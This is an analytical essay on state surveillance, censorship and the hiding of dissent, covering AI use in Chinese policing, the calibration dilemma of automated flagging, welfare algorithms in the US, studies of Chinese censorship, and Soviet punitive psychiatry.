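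Much of the evidence cited for Chinese authorities' use of language models consists of announcements. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had integrated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. County police in Gansu wrote that their own DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to build profiles from prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. Pudong, whose City Brain is better documented, has not announced how it uses language models.

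AI also steers what people read. Ryan and colleagues describe Chinese platforms that rank officially approved posts higher and politically risky ones lower, so a user can publish a criticism that few others will see. Human censors still supply much of the political judgement. In more than 100 job advertisements for online censors, employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen" and expected even junior staff to help correct the software's mistakes.

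Anthropic, the American company that makes the model Claude, provides more direct evidence of surveillance with language models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the surveillance cases involved people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a consultant to the security services used Claude to build software that collects data from mobile phone companies and compiles files on individuals. A few years earlier, that work might have needed a team of programmers.

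In the Chinese case, operators used Claude to produce dossiers, investigative "clue reports" and daily summaries, according to the rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). They targeted Catholic cardinals across Asia, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners, among others. People linked to Chinese security agencies also used Claude against those organising commemorations of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Many of these targets live outside mainland China, so the operation resembles espionage more than the management of a resident population. The Malian system is closer to automated social management.

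Anthropic could report only what it detected on its own product, and the links it drew between users and governments are its own assessments. The cases show that such use occurs, but not how common it is or how many arrests or other penalties followed.

Automated systems are more limited in languages with few speakers. The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* describes an executive's sales claim to police officers that his company's software could decipher more than 200 Chinese dialects and minority languages. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle China's minority languages poorly, because companies have little to gain from serving such small groups. The state is therefore paying to develop models for these languages. A laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which the Ministry of Education established in 2023, develops models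 for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. It aims to build a platform that monitors public opinion, issues early warnings and supports official decisions.

In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the student Oliver Lopez reports that the models he tested wrote hate speech when he asked in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian, although Chinese law has long prohibited content that incites ethnic hatred. He concludes that AI is weaker at policing these languages than many people assume, and that the state's progress in teaching models minority languages is not reaching commercial products. His test is indirect evidence about the police, who may use models that the public cannot try. If police models share the weakness, speakers of these languages may escape some detection, but software that misreads a joke or a prayer could also flag them wrongly.

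### Hong Kong's AI City Brain

On 16 September 2026, Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, announced plans for an "AI City Brain" in his Policy Address. The system would use AI to combine and analyse data from government departments and digital infrastructure in real time. The government says it aims to improve urban management and emergency response, and a senior official later said the system was not intended to surveil individuals.

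HRIC points out that the plan includes the Security Bureau's Emergency Monitoring and Support Centre and a police-led platform for major incidents. It worries about how the authorities could use the combined data if there are no clear limits on access and storage and no independent oversight. The official denial and HRIC's objection could both be right. A platform that combines ambulance, traffic and camera data to manage a flood could also help police follow a march, even if the government does not intend that use.

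Pudong's City Brain already shares video with the police, which is some reason for caution about Hong Kong's system. But Hong Kong's system is still a plan, so nobody can judge it by its use yet. The rules on who may search the data, for what purpose and for how long will be better evidence than the statement of intent.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that every system of this kind faces the calibration dilemma. If officials lower the threshold, they catch more opponents but also act against more innocent people, who may turn against the government.

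The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom 100 are active opponents, and it classifies 99% of the opponents and 99% of everyone else correctly. It flags 99 of the opponents, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 people flagged, slightly less than 1% are opponents.

Whether it pays a ruler to act on a flag depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *b* the ruler's benefit from acting against a real opponent, and *c* the ruler's cost from acting against someone else. The expected benefit of acting is *pb* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Acting pays if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

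*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The example has 101 wrong flags for every right one, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if *b* is more than 101 times *c*.

Now suppose officials raise the threshold until the system flags 60 opponents and 100 other people:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents flagged | 99 | 60 |
| Opponents missed | 1 | 40 |
| Other people flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
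| Chance that a flag is right | 1% | 37.5% |
| Acting on every flag pays if *b* is more than | 101 times *c* | 1.7 times *c* |

Each arrest is now far more likely to hit a real opponent, but 40 opponents remain free and unwatched.

### Whether rulers can escape it

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. Opponents will remain rare. Citizens will change their slang, routes and phones once they learn what triggers a flag. Local officials will distort the figures to show what officials in the capital want to see, and vendors will overstate how reliable their products are.

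An imperfect system always leaves a trade-off, but the trade-off can become much easier. If the system in the example classified 99.99% of each group correctly, it would flag about 100 opponents and about 100 other people. Half the flags would be right, and acting on them would produce a net gain whenever *b* exceeded *c*. The harder obstacle is reaching such accuracy when frightened people hide their opinions, because developers then have no reliable record of who opposes the government and so can't properly train or test the system.

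Police can also increase the share of flags that are correct by scanning fewer people. If they apply the original 99% system to 10,000 petitioners, including all 100 opponents, it flags 99 opponents and 99 others. Half the flags are again correct, without any improvement in the software. Lists of "sensitive individuals" and "focus groups" could narrow the search in this way. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better on known suspects than on millions of ordinary citizens. But the government may then overlook discontent outside the lists, such as the widely shared frustration behind the White Paper protests of 2022.

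Soft control offers another way to ease the dilemma, because a mild response usually costs the ruler less when the flag is wrong. The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units:

| Response | Benefit if right (*b*) | Cost if wrong (*c*) | Acting pays if *p* exceeds | Worth doing on a 1% flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | No |
| Warning visit | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Delayed permit | 5 | 0.1 | 2.0% | No |

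The warning visit benefits the ruler overall, even though about 99 in 100 visits go to the wrong person. The delayed permit does not, because it achieves too little, even though errors do the ruler little harm. A milder response therefore helps the ruler only if it reduces the harm from errors by more than it reduces the benefit of success.

Visits can also provide better information for a later arrest. Suppose grid workers visit all 10,098 people whom the system flagged, and correctly judge 90% of the opponents and 90% of the others. About 89 opponents and 1,000 other people remain under suspicion, and the chance that each is an opponent rises to about 8%. That is still slightly too low for an arrest under the figures in the table. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise it to about 45%. The checks would wrongly clear some opponents and require many staff.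 Anastasopoulos and Lian note that human checks create a backlog, which removes much of the speed that made AI attractive. Language models may shorten the backlog by drafting files, but a file that only restates the evidence behind the original flag is not an independent check.

The rule includes harm only to the extent that it affects the ruler. A man who loses his business because a permit took six months is seriously harmed, but *c* stays low unless he protests, persuades others or makes the government pay. Soft measures therefore ease the ruler's dilemma partly by leaving innocent people to suffer the harm from mistakes.

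Surveillance may also deter people it never correctly identifies. Experts cited in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser consider surveillance successful even when the software fails to deduce behaviour, because being watched inhibits unrest and crime. Anastasopoulos and Lian call exaggerating AI's powers a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They argue that the bluff can collapse once people see the system fail. Until then, it also leads the ruler to underestimate discontent, because people pretend to be loyal.

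The simple rule can also understate the risk of mild measures because it treats every mistake separately, while grievances can combine. If 9,999 people receive the same unexplained restriction in the same week, they may find one another and protest together, and the total cost could be far more than 9,999 times *c*. Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of such a backlash is China's pandemic policy, which the government abruptly loosened after protests. Those controls were conspicuous, affected huge numbers of people at once and screened for infection rather than opposition, so they are weak evidence about quiet measures used against one person at a time.

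The dilemma therefore probably constrains soft control less than it constrains arrests. That conclusion relies on invented values, and measuring *b* and *c* for a real government would be difficult.

### Benefits and bundled scores

Giving someone a benefit by mistake can cause the authorities even less trouble than warning someone by mistake, because people who wrongly receive a benefit seldom complain. The political scientist Jennifer Pan has studied income support in China as a means of control. In an invented example, a city grants income support to a laid-off worker whom its software has flagged as a possible protest organiser. A caseworker visits him every month to check his income, and hears about his friends and plans. The worker also now has a payment he could lose. If the flag was wrong, the city has spent a little money on a poor household. The city's figures for household income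 improve whether or not the flag was right.

A ruler can also get private citizens to apply the pressure. The economist Jean Tirole's *Digital Dystopia* models social scores that combine political and everyday conduct. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 residents, 50 often fail to pay rent and a different 50 have signed a petition against the mayor. The town publishes a single score for each resident, which is low for all 100. A landlord can tell only that a low-scoring applicant has a 50% chance of being a bad payer, and turns her away. If the town published separate scores, the landlord could ignore the political one and rent to a petitioner who paid on time. With the single score, that petitioner loses a home because of her politics, even though the landlord may agree with them and no official has contacted her.

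The bundle works less well if dissent is common. If 450 residents had signed the petition, only 10% of those with low scores would be bad payers, and a landlord who refused everyone with a low score would turn away half the town. People might also take a low score as a sign of courage.

Chinese officials already group political risks with ordinary ones, though not necessarily in one score. The Star's *China's police pledge to build new quality combat capacity* (2024) reports that police have pledged to use big data to predict and prevent risks. The Ministry of Public Security's list of those risks includes phone scams, offshore gambling, political rumours and "disruptive and subversive activities". The Chongqing patent similarly treats unemployment and inflammatory posts as signs of the same danger.

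### Who pays for mistakes in American welfare

Democratic governments also use software to decide whom to help and whom to suspect. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six state and county systems and tracks changes in features such as appeals, human oversight and who bears the consequences when the system wrongly flags someone. Dedyaev considers this last feature decisive.

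In 2013, Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. It could declare a claimant a fraudster without human involvement, and the state then demanded repayment with a large penalty. It falsely accused about 40,000 people. Dedyaev says the effort to reverse this took nine years. It required lawsuits, a change in the law, a decision by the state's Supreme Court in 2022 and a $20 million settlement in 2024, equivalent to about $500 for each person accused. In terms of the rule above, the harm to claimants was large from the start, but *c* stayed low for the agency until courts and legislators raised it.

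Los Angeles County uses a broadly similar predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness. If the model is wrong, the county may help someone who did not need it. The system has no penalties, and people make the decisions with the model's help. Dedyaev found no drift towards punishment over four years, despite political and financial pressure that might have caused it. Preliminary assessments suggest that the programme substantially reduced homelessness, but the main experimental results were unpublished when he wrote.

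Dedyaev argues that systems tend to drift towards control because officials can count money saved and violations detected more easily than crises prevented. New York's labour department publicly claimed credit for preventing more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud. When state auditors asked for evidence, the department could not document the figure and refused to give them the data to assess it independently.

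Automated systems can also steer people who are not suspected of anything. In Illinois, an algorithm selects a health plan for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes, if they do not choose one themselves. After 90 days the choice becomes fixed. Officials treat silence as consent, although a recipient may have missed the letter about the choice.

Dedyaev chose his six cases to illustrate different parts of his argument and coded them alone. He also relied on documents, which are more plentiful where people sued or complained, so he may have missed quieter changes. His study cannot show how often welfare systems drift. The cases do not concern political opponents, but they show that the same kind of model can help or punish people under the same kind of government, depending on what officials do with a flag and who bears the consequences if the flag is wrong.

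Countries differ more in how people can challenge a system's mistakes than in the software itself. Michigan's claimants could sue the state, and they eventually won. In Shanghai, defence lawyers do not receive information about the algorithms and data behind the 206 System, so a lawyer who suspects an error in a client's case has little evidence to prove it.

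## How complaints and unwelcome information are hidden

Officials can hide a complaint from the public or from their own superiors. A national leader benefits when the public does not hear about a local failure, but he usually wants to hear about it himself so that he can identify and replace bad mayors. The mayor would rather hide it from both the public and the leader. Most of the detailed evidence comes from China, where researchers have recorded posts before censors deleted them and compared residents' complaints with what local officials passed on to their superiors.

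### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides Chinese censorship into three forms. One is fear, which works through punishment or the threat of it. Chinese speech laws are vague enough to cover a wide range of people, but officials mainly use them against journalists, activists, academics and people with large online followings. By 2017, punishments had increased under Xi Jinping, but ordinary internet users still rarely faced them.

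Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach without putting it off limits. The best-known example is China's Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites. A user can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), but has to find one, install it and often pay for it. Within China, social media companies add friction by deleting posts and filtering keywords.

Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. Government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year under false names, cheering for the government and distracting readers, mostly around crises. Newspapers also receive instructions to coordinate their articles at sensitive times.

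Censorship through fear leaves evidence, because when a journalist goes to prison, colleagues know why. Friction, which makes information harder to reach, and flooding, which buries it under other content, leave much less. Few readers notice when a stranger's post is deleted, and a page that fails to load looks like a technical fault. In a survey of urban residents in China, only half of the internet users knew that the Great Firewall existed. Flooding removes nothing, so readers have no missing content to notice. Counts of arrests or closed newspapers don't capture either method.

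This low visibility protects the government from the anger that Roberts finds among people who notice censorship. Only about 3% to 5% of urban residents reported using a VPN. Many of those who knew they could get around the Firewall but did not do so said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much trouble. VPN users were richer, younger, better educated and more interested in politics than other people, which may help explain why Guriev and Treisman found educated respondents more sceptical of censored media.

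Friction fails when people suddenly notice it. When the government blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, mainland users who were used to it downloaded VPNs, which also let them reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. Roberts and her co-author William Hobbs believe there were millions of these downloads. VPN use also rose in the days after the 2015 explosion in the port city of Tianjin. A government that wants friction to go unnoticed therefore does better to block a website before people depend on it.

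### What Chinese censors deleted

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether censors delete criticism of the state or anything that could help people act together, even if it praises the state. In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors reached them, then later checked which had been deleted. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game. Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall, usually within a day.

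The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. When the event was a protest or otherwise had potential for collective action, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at quieter times for the same topic. The share was 1 point lower during bursts about government policies and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

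They then compared critical posts with supportive ones. Censors deleted about 80% of both kinds when the subject was Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia or bombings over housing demolition in Fuzhou, and about 10% of both kinds when it was the one-child policy, corruption policy or rising food prices. Censors left up a post that called a city government shameless and said its officials all had mistresses, but deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's rules on demolition. They also removed a false rumour that iodised salt protects people from radiation, which had no connection with the state but had set off a rush to buy salt. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they deleted heavily at all times.

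This study could include only posts that had appeared online, but many websites review posts before publishing them. The same researchers therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They opened accounts on 100 websites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own between April and July 2013. Each account submitted two posts about different events, one supporting the government and one criticising it. Only one of the two events involved collective action. The researchers randomised which event the critical post was about, the order of the posts, and the specific events. Writing about a collective action event raised the probability of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or criticised the government made no clear difference.

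The finding does not mean that people could criticise the government safely. King and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses arrests, threats and the resulting self-censorship, and that these may affect the discussions the government cares about most. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* that many posts in the 2013 study appeared while the government was inviting criticism of its proposals in public consultations. Censors may not tolerate such criticism when the government has not asked for it. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky favour a more cautious version of the original conclusion.

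Later research suggests that censors also target criticism itself. Talgatova's review cites several studies, in China and elsewhere, in which governments censored criticism and challenges to their political primacy even when the posts did not help people to organise. One found that Chinese censors tolerated complaints about the government's performance more than challenges to the Party's right to rule. *Dilemma of Criticism* similarly contrasts the collective action explanation with research concluding that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

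The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim that in the early 2010s, Chinese censors left a lot of criticism online and gave priority to removing posts about collective action. The remaining posts can mislead anyone who uses them to measure discontent. For example, a reader may find ten complaints about a polluting factory but never learn that hundreds of villagers have marched to its gates. The people who complained may also think that nobody else is willing to act.

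Deletion can distort official archives as well. Talgatova describes research on criminal cases missing from China's public database of court decisions. If officials selectively delete cases, anyone who uses the database to judge the courts will see a sample that favours the government.

### When people do not look

If people already wanted the news and only friction kept them from it, they would read it once the friction was gone. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested this on university students in Beijing. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives the sample as about 1,400, while Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives 1,800 for an earlier version of the paper.

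Chen and Yang gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship. The rest kept the internet access they already had. During the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some students in both groups to visit blocked Western news sites, first with four newsletters introducing foreign websites and then with news quizzes that paid small rewards. Some students received only the tools and others only the encouragement, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two.

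Fewer than 5% of the students who received the tools without encouragement used them to read foreign news. Among those who received both, average time on the Chinese-language website of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with 12.9 minutes for the newspaper's American subscribers. These students kept reading after the rewards ended, and 52% of those newly exposed to foreign news showed interest in paying for the tools.

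SCCEI reports large differences between these newly exposed students and those who remained unexposed:

| Outcome | Difference among newly exposed students |
|---|---|
| Awareness of protests such as Hong Kong's in 2014 | 42.4% higher |
| Trust in China's government | 21.3% lower |
| Rating of China's economic performance, from 1 to 10 | 1.25 points lower |
| Rating of China's political performance, from 1 to 10 | 1.31 points lower |
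| Plans to attend graduate school abroad | 64% more likely |

The students rated the government's performance lower because they knew more, not because it had started to perform worse for them in particular. This matters for aggregate welfare metrics because censorship had probably been raising their earlier ratings. However, the students may not represent the wider population, and those who planned to study abroad may not have gone.

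The news also spread slowly. Students who did not actively read foreign news were on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about a sensitive event correctly if they had a roommate who did. Suppose 1,000 students receive free access, 50 of them read foreign news, and each of the 50 has three roommates who do not. About 19 of the 150 roommates would learn of an event they would otherwise have missed. Chen and Yang use a model of low demand and limited transmission to argue that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people gained uncensored access.

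SCCEI attributes the low demand mainly to students underestimating the value of the censored news, rather than to fear or a lack of interest in politics. People who have never seen a foreign report on their own city have little reason to suspect they are missing anything.

### Complaints that do not reach the top

King and colleagues suggest that China's leaders might tolerate some online criticism partly because it could help them identify and replace corrupt or incompetent local officials. But leaders cannot read millions of posts themselves. They depend on subordinates to pass on the important ones, and some posts accuse those subordinates or their colleagues.

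*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) draws on rarely available messages between a Chinese monitoring agency and higher officials. The agency collected complaints that residents had posted publicly online, so Pan and Chen could compare the posts with the agency's reports and see which complaints it had left out.

The agency systematically withheld complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials. Stanford News (2018) reports that it was less likely to tell its superiors about accusations that city officials had committed embezzlement, graft or violence than about complaints on issues such as pollution or education policy. Pan and Chen considered whether staff had only left out hearsay, unreliable claims or minor problems. But staff who were only checking reliability would have less reason to treat complaints differently depending on whom they accused.

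The archive shows that a complaint can remain visible to the public but be missing from the reports sent to higher officials. A resident who reads the local forum may therefore know more about a corrupt official than the superior who could dismiss him. Because the archive comes from one agency, it cannot show how much Chinese officials conceal overall.

Small omissions can add up when information passes through several offices. Suppose a district receives 100 complaints about pollution and 100 about official misconduct, which pass through three offices to reach the capital. If each office forwards 95% of the pollution complaints and 70% of the misconduct complaints, about 86 and 34 arrive. Pollution now accounts for 72% of the complaints instead of half, even though each office forwarded most of what it received. An analyst in the capital could conclude that residents trust their officials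 and mainly want cleaner air.

### Why officials intercept petitioners

A complainant who gets no answer locally may travel to a higher office to petition in person. The higher office then learns that something has gone wrong, and her petition can damage the careers of the local officials.

*The Rise of the Chinese Security State* (Wang and Minzner, 2015) traces this pressure to a February 1991 directive. After the Tiananmen protests and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, the Party told leaders at every level to set targets for social order and tie them to officials' pay and promotion. It made these "priority targets with veto power", so failing one could cancel an official's good results in everything else.

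A county leader can keep petitioners at home by solving their problems or by stopping them from travelling. Suppose officials underpaid a farmer by 200,000 yuan for her land. Paying her what she is owed would remove her reason to petition, but hiring two men to turn her back at the railway station might cost only 5,000 yuan. If the leader's superiors count only the petitions that reach them, both choices produce the same figure. The veto makes the leader willing to spend a lot to avoid a petition, but it gives him no reason to treat the farmer fairly when stopping her is cheaper.

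Wang and Minzner describe local authorities who hired thugs to intercept petitioners and put pressure on their families and friends to make them give up. Interception hides a grievance from higher officials, and pressure through relatives may leave no official record of the grievance. In 2013, a deputy township head in Sichuan said he was resigning partly because he had to spend four months a year on maintaining stability, which left only four for "real" government work.

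The same targets also led officials to make concessions. Groups that could threaten disruption sometimes won compensation, which gave others a reason to be disruptive. A low petition count can therefore mean that officials settled disputes, bought off the loudest groups or stopped people at the station. Wang and Minzner's account ends in 2015, when the authorities were already reconsidering parts of the system, so it is not evidence about current practice.

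Chinese police responded to targets in a similar way in the 1980s. Surveys found that many local police with high quotas for solving crimes left some crimes unreported. If a station solves 60 of 100 crimes, its success rate is 60%. If it leaves 25 of the unsolved crimes out of the register, the rate rises to 80%, although it has solved no more crimes. Officials can also record complaints but relabel them so that they do not count.

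### Checking growth figures from space

Governments can also hide bad news by overstating economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) compares official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, with satellite records of night-time light. Streets, factories and homes usually become brighter as an economy grows, and a statistics office cannot easily alter the satellite records.

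According to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and ranked them by political freedom with an index from Freedom House. He then estimated how much reported GDP rises when night-time light increases by a given percentage, which economists call an elasticity. If all governments reported GDP honestly and light tracked output equally well everywhere, the elasticity should not depend on the type of government.

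The same increase in night-time light accompanied more reported GDP growth in more authoritarian countries. If a 10% increase in light usually accompanies 2% GDP growth in a democracy, it would accompany reported growth of about 2.7% in an autocracy. Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

An error of 0.7 percentage points would be easy to miss in any one year, but it accumulates. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 49% larger after 20 years. If its government reports 2.7% each year, the official figures show an increase of 70%. Official income per head would be about 15% too high if the starting figure and the population count were correct.

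The main doubt about this method is whether light tracks output equally well in every country. A new factory or motorway adds a lot of light, whereas a bank or software company can earn more without adding much. If autocracies tend to grow in ways that produce less light, they could report honestly and still appear to exaggerate. Martinez responds that differences in economic structure, level of development and many other characteristics do not explain the pattern. The gap is also larger where governments have stronger reasons to exaggerate or face weaker constraints, which fits manipulation better than a difference in lighting. But he can account only for differences he can measure. The 35% is an average, so it cannot be used to correct one country's figure for one year.

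The comparison also does not show who changed the figures. A president may have ordered his statisticians to inflate the total, in which case he knows the truth. But he may believe the total if hundreds of local officials each exaggerated to win promotion.

### How software can lose a minority's objections

People sometimes suppress information without being ordered to. Talgatova cites a study which found that private media firms in Russia disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-regime messages, even without explicit instructions from the state. Those firms still chose what to remove, but software can hide an objection without anyone choosing to hide it.

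In their 2013 experiment on 100 Chinese websites, King and colleagues found that 66 used software to hold some posts for review, probably by matching keywords. The software held 40% of all the posts they submitted, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of the posts disappeared at this stage. The software was poor at identifying posts about collective action, and if anything it held more posts supporting the government than criticising it. A keyword filter can't distinguish a complaint about a mayor's corruption from praise for his arrest if both contain the word "corruption". Human censors had to do most of the accurate sorting afterwards.

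Newer software that groups and summarises comments can lose opinions in a less obvious way. Suppose a city asks residents about a plan to redevelop a market and receives 10,000 comments. Fifty come from stallholders who say that officials threatened them. The software groups comments with similar meanings, counts each group and writes a one-page summary. To keep the summary short, its designer set it to leave out any group with less than 1% of the comments, here fewer than 100. The software therefore puts the stallholders' comments in a category of 500 labelled "other". The mayor reads that most residents support the plan and some worry about parking, but the summary doesn't mention that stallholders say officials threatened them.

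The designer only wanted a readable page, but his rule excludes every view held by a small enough group. It is especially likely to exclude dissenting groups, because people who fear punishment are less likely to comment. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, since fifty reports of threats deserve more of a mayor's attention than 1,000 comments about parking.

Sampling can cause a similar loss. Suppose the software saves time by summarising a random 200 of the 10,000 comments. Each has a 99.5% chance of not coming from a stallholder, so the chance that none of the 200 does is 0.995^200, or about 37%. Even if a stallholder's comment is included, the software may merge it with complaints about a rushed timetable and report only "concerns about the process". The mayor then cannot learn from the summary that anyone threatened the stallholders.

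The city could reduce these losses at little cost. It could list small groups separately and link each sentence of the summary to the comments behind it. An official could also read some of what the summary left out. If she reads 100 random comments from the full 10,000, she has about a 61% chance of finding none from the stallholders. If she reads 100 from the pile marked "other", she can expect to find about ten of theirs.

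These invented figures show how such a loss can happen, not how often it happens in real systems. An auditor could measure how often it happens by counting the distinct objections in the original comments and checking how many appear in the summary. This is easier than investigating deleted posts, because the city usually still has the original comments. But the auditor needs access to them, and a mayor who is happy with the summary may see no reason to grant it.

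## How dissenting people are relabelled or removed from the count

A government can reclassify a man who criticized it online as a tax evader, a psychiatric patient or a suspected carrier of disease, so that a count of dissenters no longer includes him. Other critics drop out of the count when they emigrate or officials force them out of the country.

### Critics charged with ordinary crimes

In September 2020, a Chinese court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon and long-time critic of the government, to 18 years in prison for corruption. Some observers believed he was really being punished for criticising the Communist Party. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu use the title phrase for charging opponents with crimes unrelated to their activism, and "blatant repression" for charging them over the activism itself.

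Pan and colleagues argue that a government does better to charge a critic with a real offence than with an invented one, which a security camera could disprove. Real offences are easier to find when many people break a law that officials seldom enforce. High nominal tax rates in China, for example, make evasion common among private entrepreneurs, so the authorities can choose whom to prosecute. But building a credible case takes time, and the public has to trust the courts. Pan and colleagues therefore expect governments to use this method mainly against critics with large followings.

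To test its effect, they surveyed 1,065 people in China online in 2022, most of them in cities. Everyone read criticisms of the government by an unnamed public figure. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups. One group read nothing about a punishment. The other three each read that the critic had been sentenced to three years in prison for spreading harmful information, tax evasion, or soliciting prostitutes and "group licentiousness".

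The *Online Appendix* (Pan, Xu and Xu 2026) gives the effects on the original scales:

| Outcome, compared with the political charge | Tax evasion | Soliciting prostitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the critic, from 1 to 5 | 0.15 lower (could be chance) | 0.41 lower |
| How reasonable the arrest was, from 0 to 10 | 1.05 higher | 1.10 higher |
| Willing to express solidarity online | 10 percentage points lower | 9 percentage points lower |

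The political charge alone lowered respondents' ratings of the critic by about one point compared with no punishment, a bigger drop than either ordinary charge added. Disguising the political charge as an ordinary one had a clearer effect on opinions of the arrest. People found the arrest more reasonable, and fewer would speak up for the critic.

Pan and colleagues think the charges worked by damaging the critic's moral authority. Respondents did rate the critic as less moral after a non-political charge, and most believed the accusation. Another possible explanation is that the charges showed the government's strength, but that would give people no reason to find the arrest more reasonable. Reminding half the respondents that their answers were anonymous made no clear difference, which suggests that few were hiding their views. However, someone who distrusted the survey might have distrusted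 the reminder too.

Pan and colleagues also examined a real crackdown, a 2013 campaign against online "rumours". They collected 13.7 million posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, about 28 critics whom the authorities arrested before or during the campaign. The authorities accused 11 of them of non-political crimes and 17 of political ones. A language model classified each post as supportive, hostile or neutral.

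| Type of charge | Supportive posts before arrest | Supportive posts after | Hostile posts before arrest | Hostile posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-political | 40% | 28% | 16% | 51% |
| Political | 42% | 58% | 21% | 19% |

These figures are consistent with the experiment but cannot prove that the charges changed opinion. The authorities chose the charges, and the critics accused of non-political crimes had been much more widely discussed beforehand. The data also omit posts that censors deleted within a day. The two kinds of charge sometimes overlap, since four of the 11 "non-political" cases involved libel, false accusation or profiting from rumours, which all concern what a person said.

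Police and prosecutors choose the label in such cases, and the study does not suggest that they used software to do so. Researchers could find these 28 people because the press had reported their arrests. A little-known critic convicted of tax evasion would be counted in the crime figures as an ordinary tax evader.

Even openly political charges can be hidden within broad official categories. The rights group Safeguard Defenders analysed around 1,400 human rights-related court cases in China from the past 15 years. More than 62% came under "Obstructing the Administration of Social Order", which includes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence the authorities use against petitioners and activists. Anyone who counted only crimes against state security would miss these cases.

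### Dissent as a mental illness

A psychiatric diagnosis discredits a critic's opinions as well as his character. *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (Van Voren, 2011) dates the systematic use of psychiatry against Soviet dissidents to the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that people who called for opposition to communism were clearly not in a normal mental state.

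The psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky and his Moscow school developed the diagnosis that fitted this belief, "sluggish schizophrenia". Its symptoms could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance", and could be so mild that the patient functioned almost normally in society. Western psychiatrists were meanwhile limiting schizophrenia to its most severe forms, according to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*. The broader Soviet concept allowed psychiatrists to declare critics of the political system legally incompetent.

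The KGB pressured doctors, and psychiatric institutions had a strict hierarchy, so no junior psychiatrist dared to contradict the Serbski Institute in Moscow. When the authorities arrested General Pyotr Grigorenko in Tashkent, a psychiatrist there found him sane. The authorities then flew him to Moscow, where the Serbski Institute declared him mentally ill.

Leading psychiatrists knew what they were doing, but van Voren thinks many others did not. In the 1990s, the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko took part in a study that re-examined sixty former victims, and found the names of friends under the original diagnoses. She realised she could have written those diagnoses herself. Someone who gave up a career and family for an idea could seem ill to a doctor who had never dared to do the same.

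Another psychiatrist, Anatoly Koryagin, examined 17 victims or potential victims. He found that people accused of slandering the state usually spent about three years in hospital, while those accused of anti-Soviet propaganda spent seven years or more. These stays matched the maximum prison sentences for the two offences. His sample was small, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for the match.

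Van Voren concludes that thousands of dissenters were put in psychiatric hospitals for political reasons. An international association recorded the names of more than a thousand, but its list left out a probably much larger group whom officials had confined for shorter periods after complaints or local quarrels. His earlier overview, *Political Abuse of Psychiatry* (2009), estimates that about a third of Soviet political prisoners in the 1970s and 1980s were in psychiatric hospitals.

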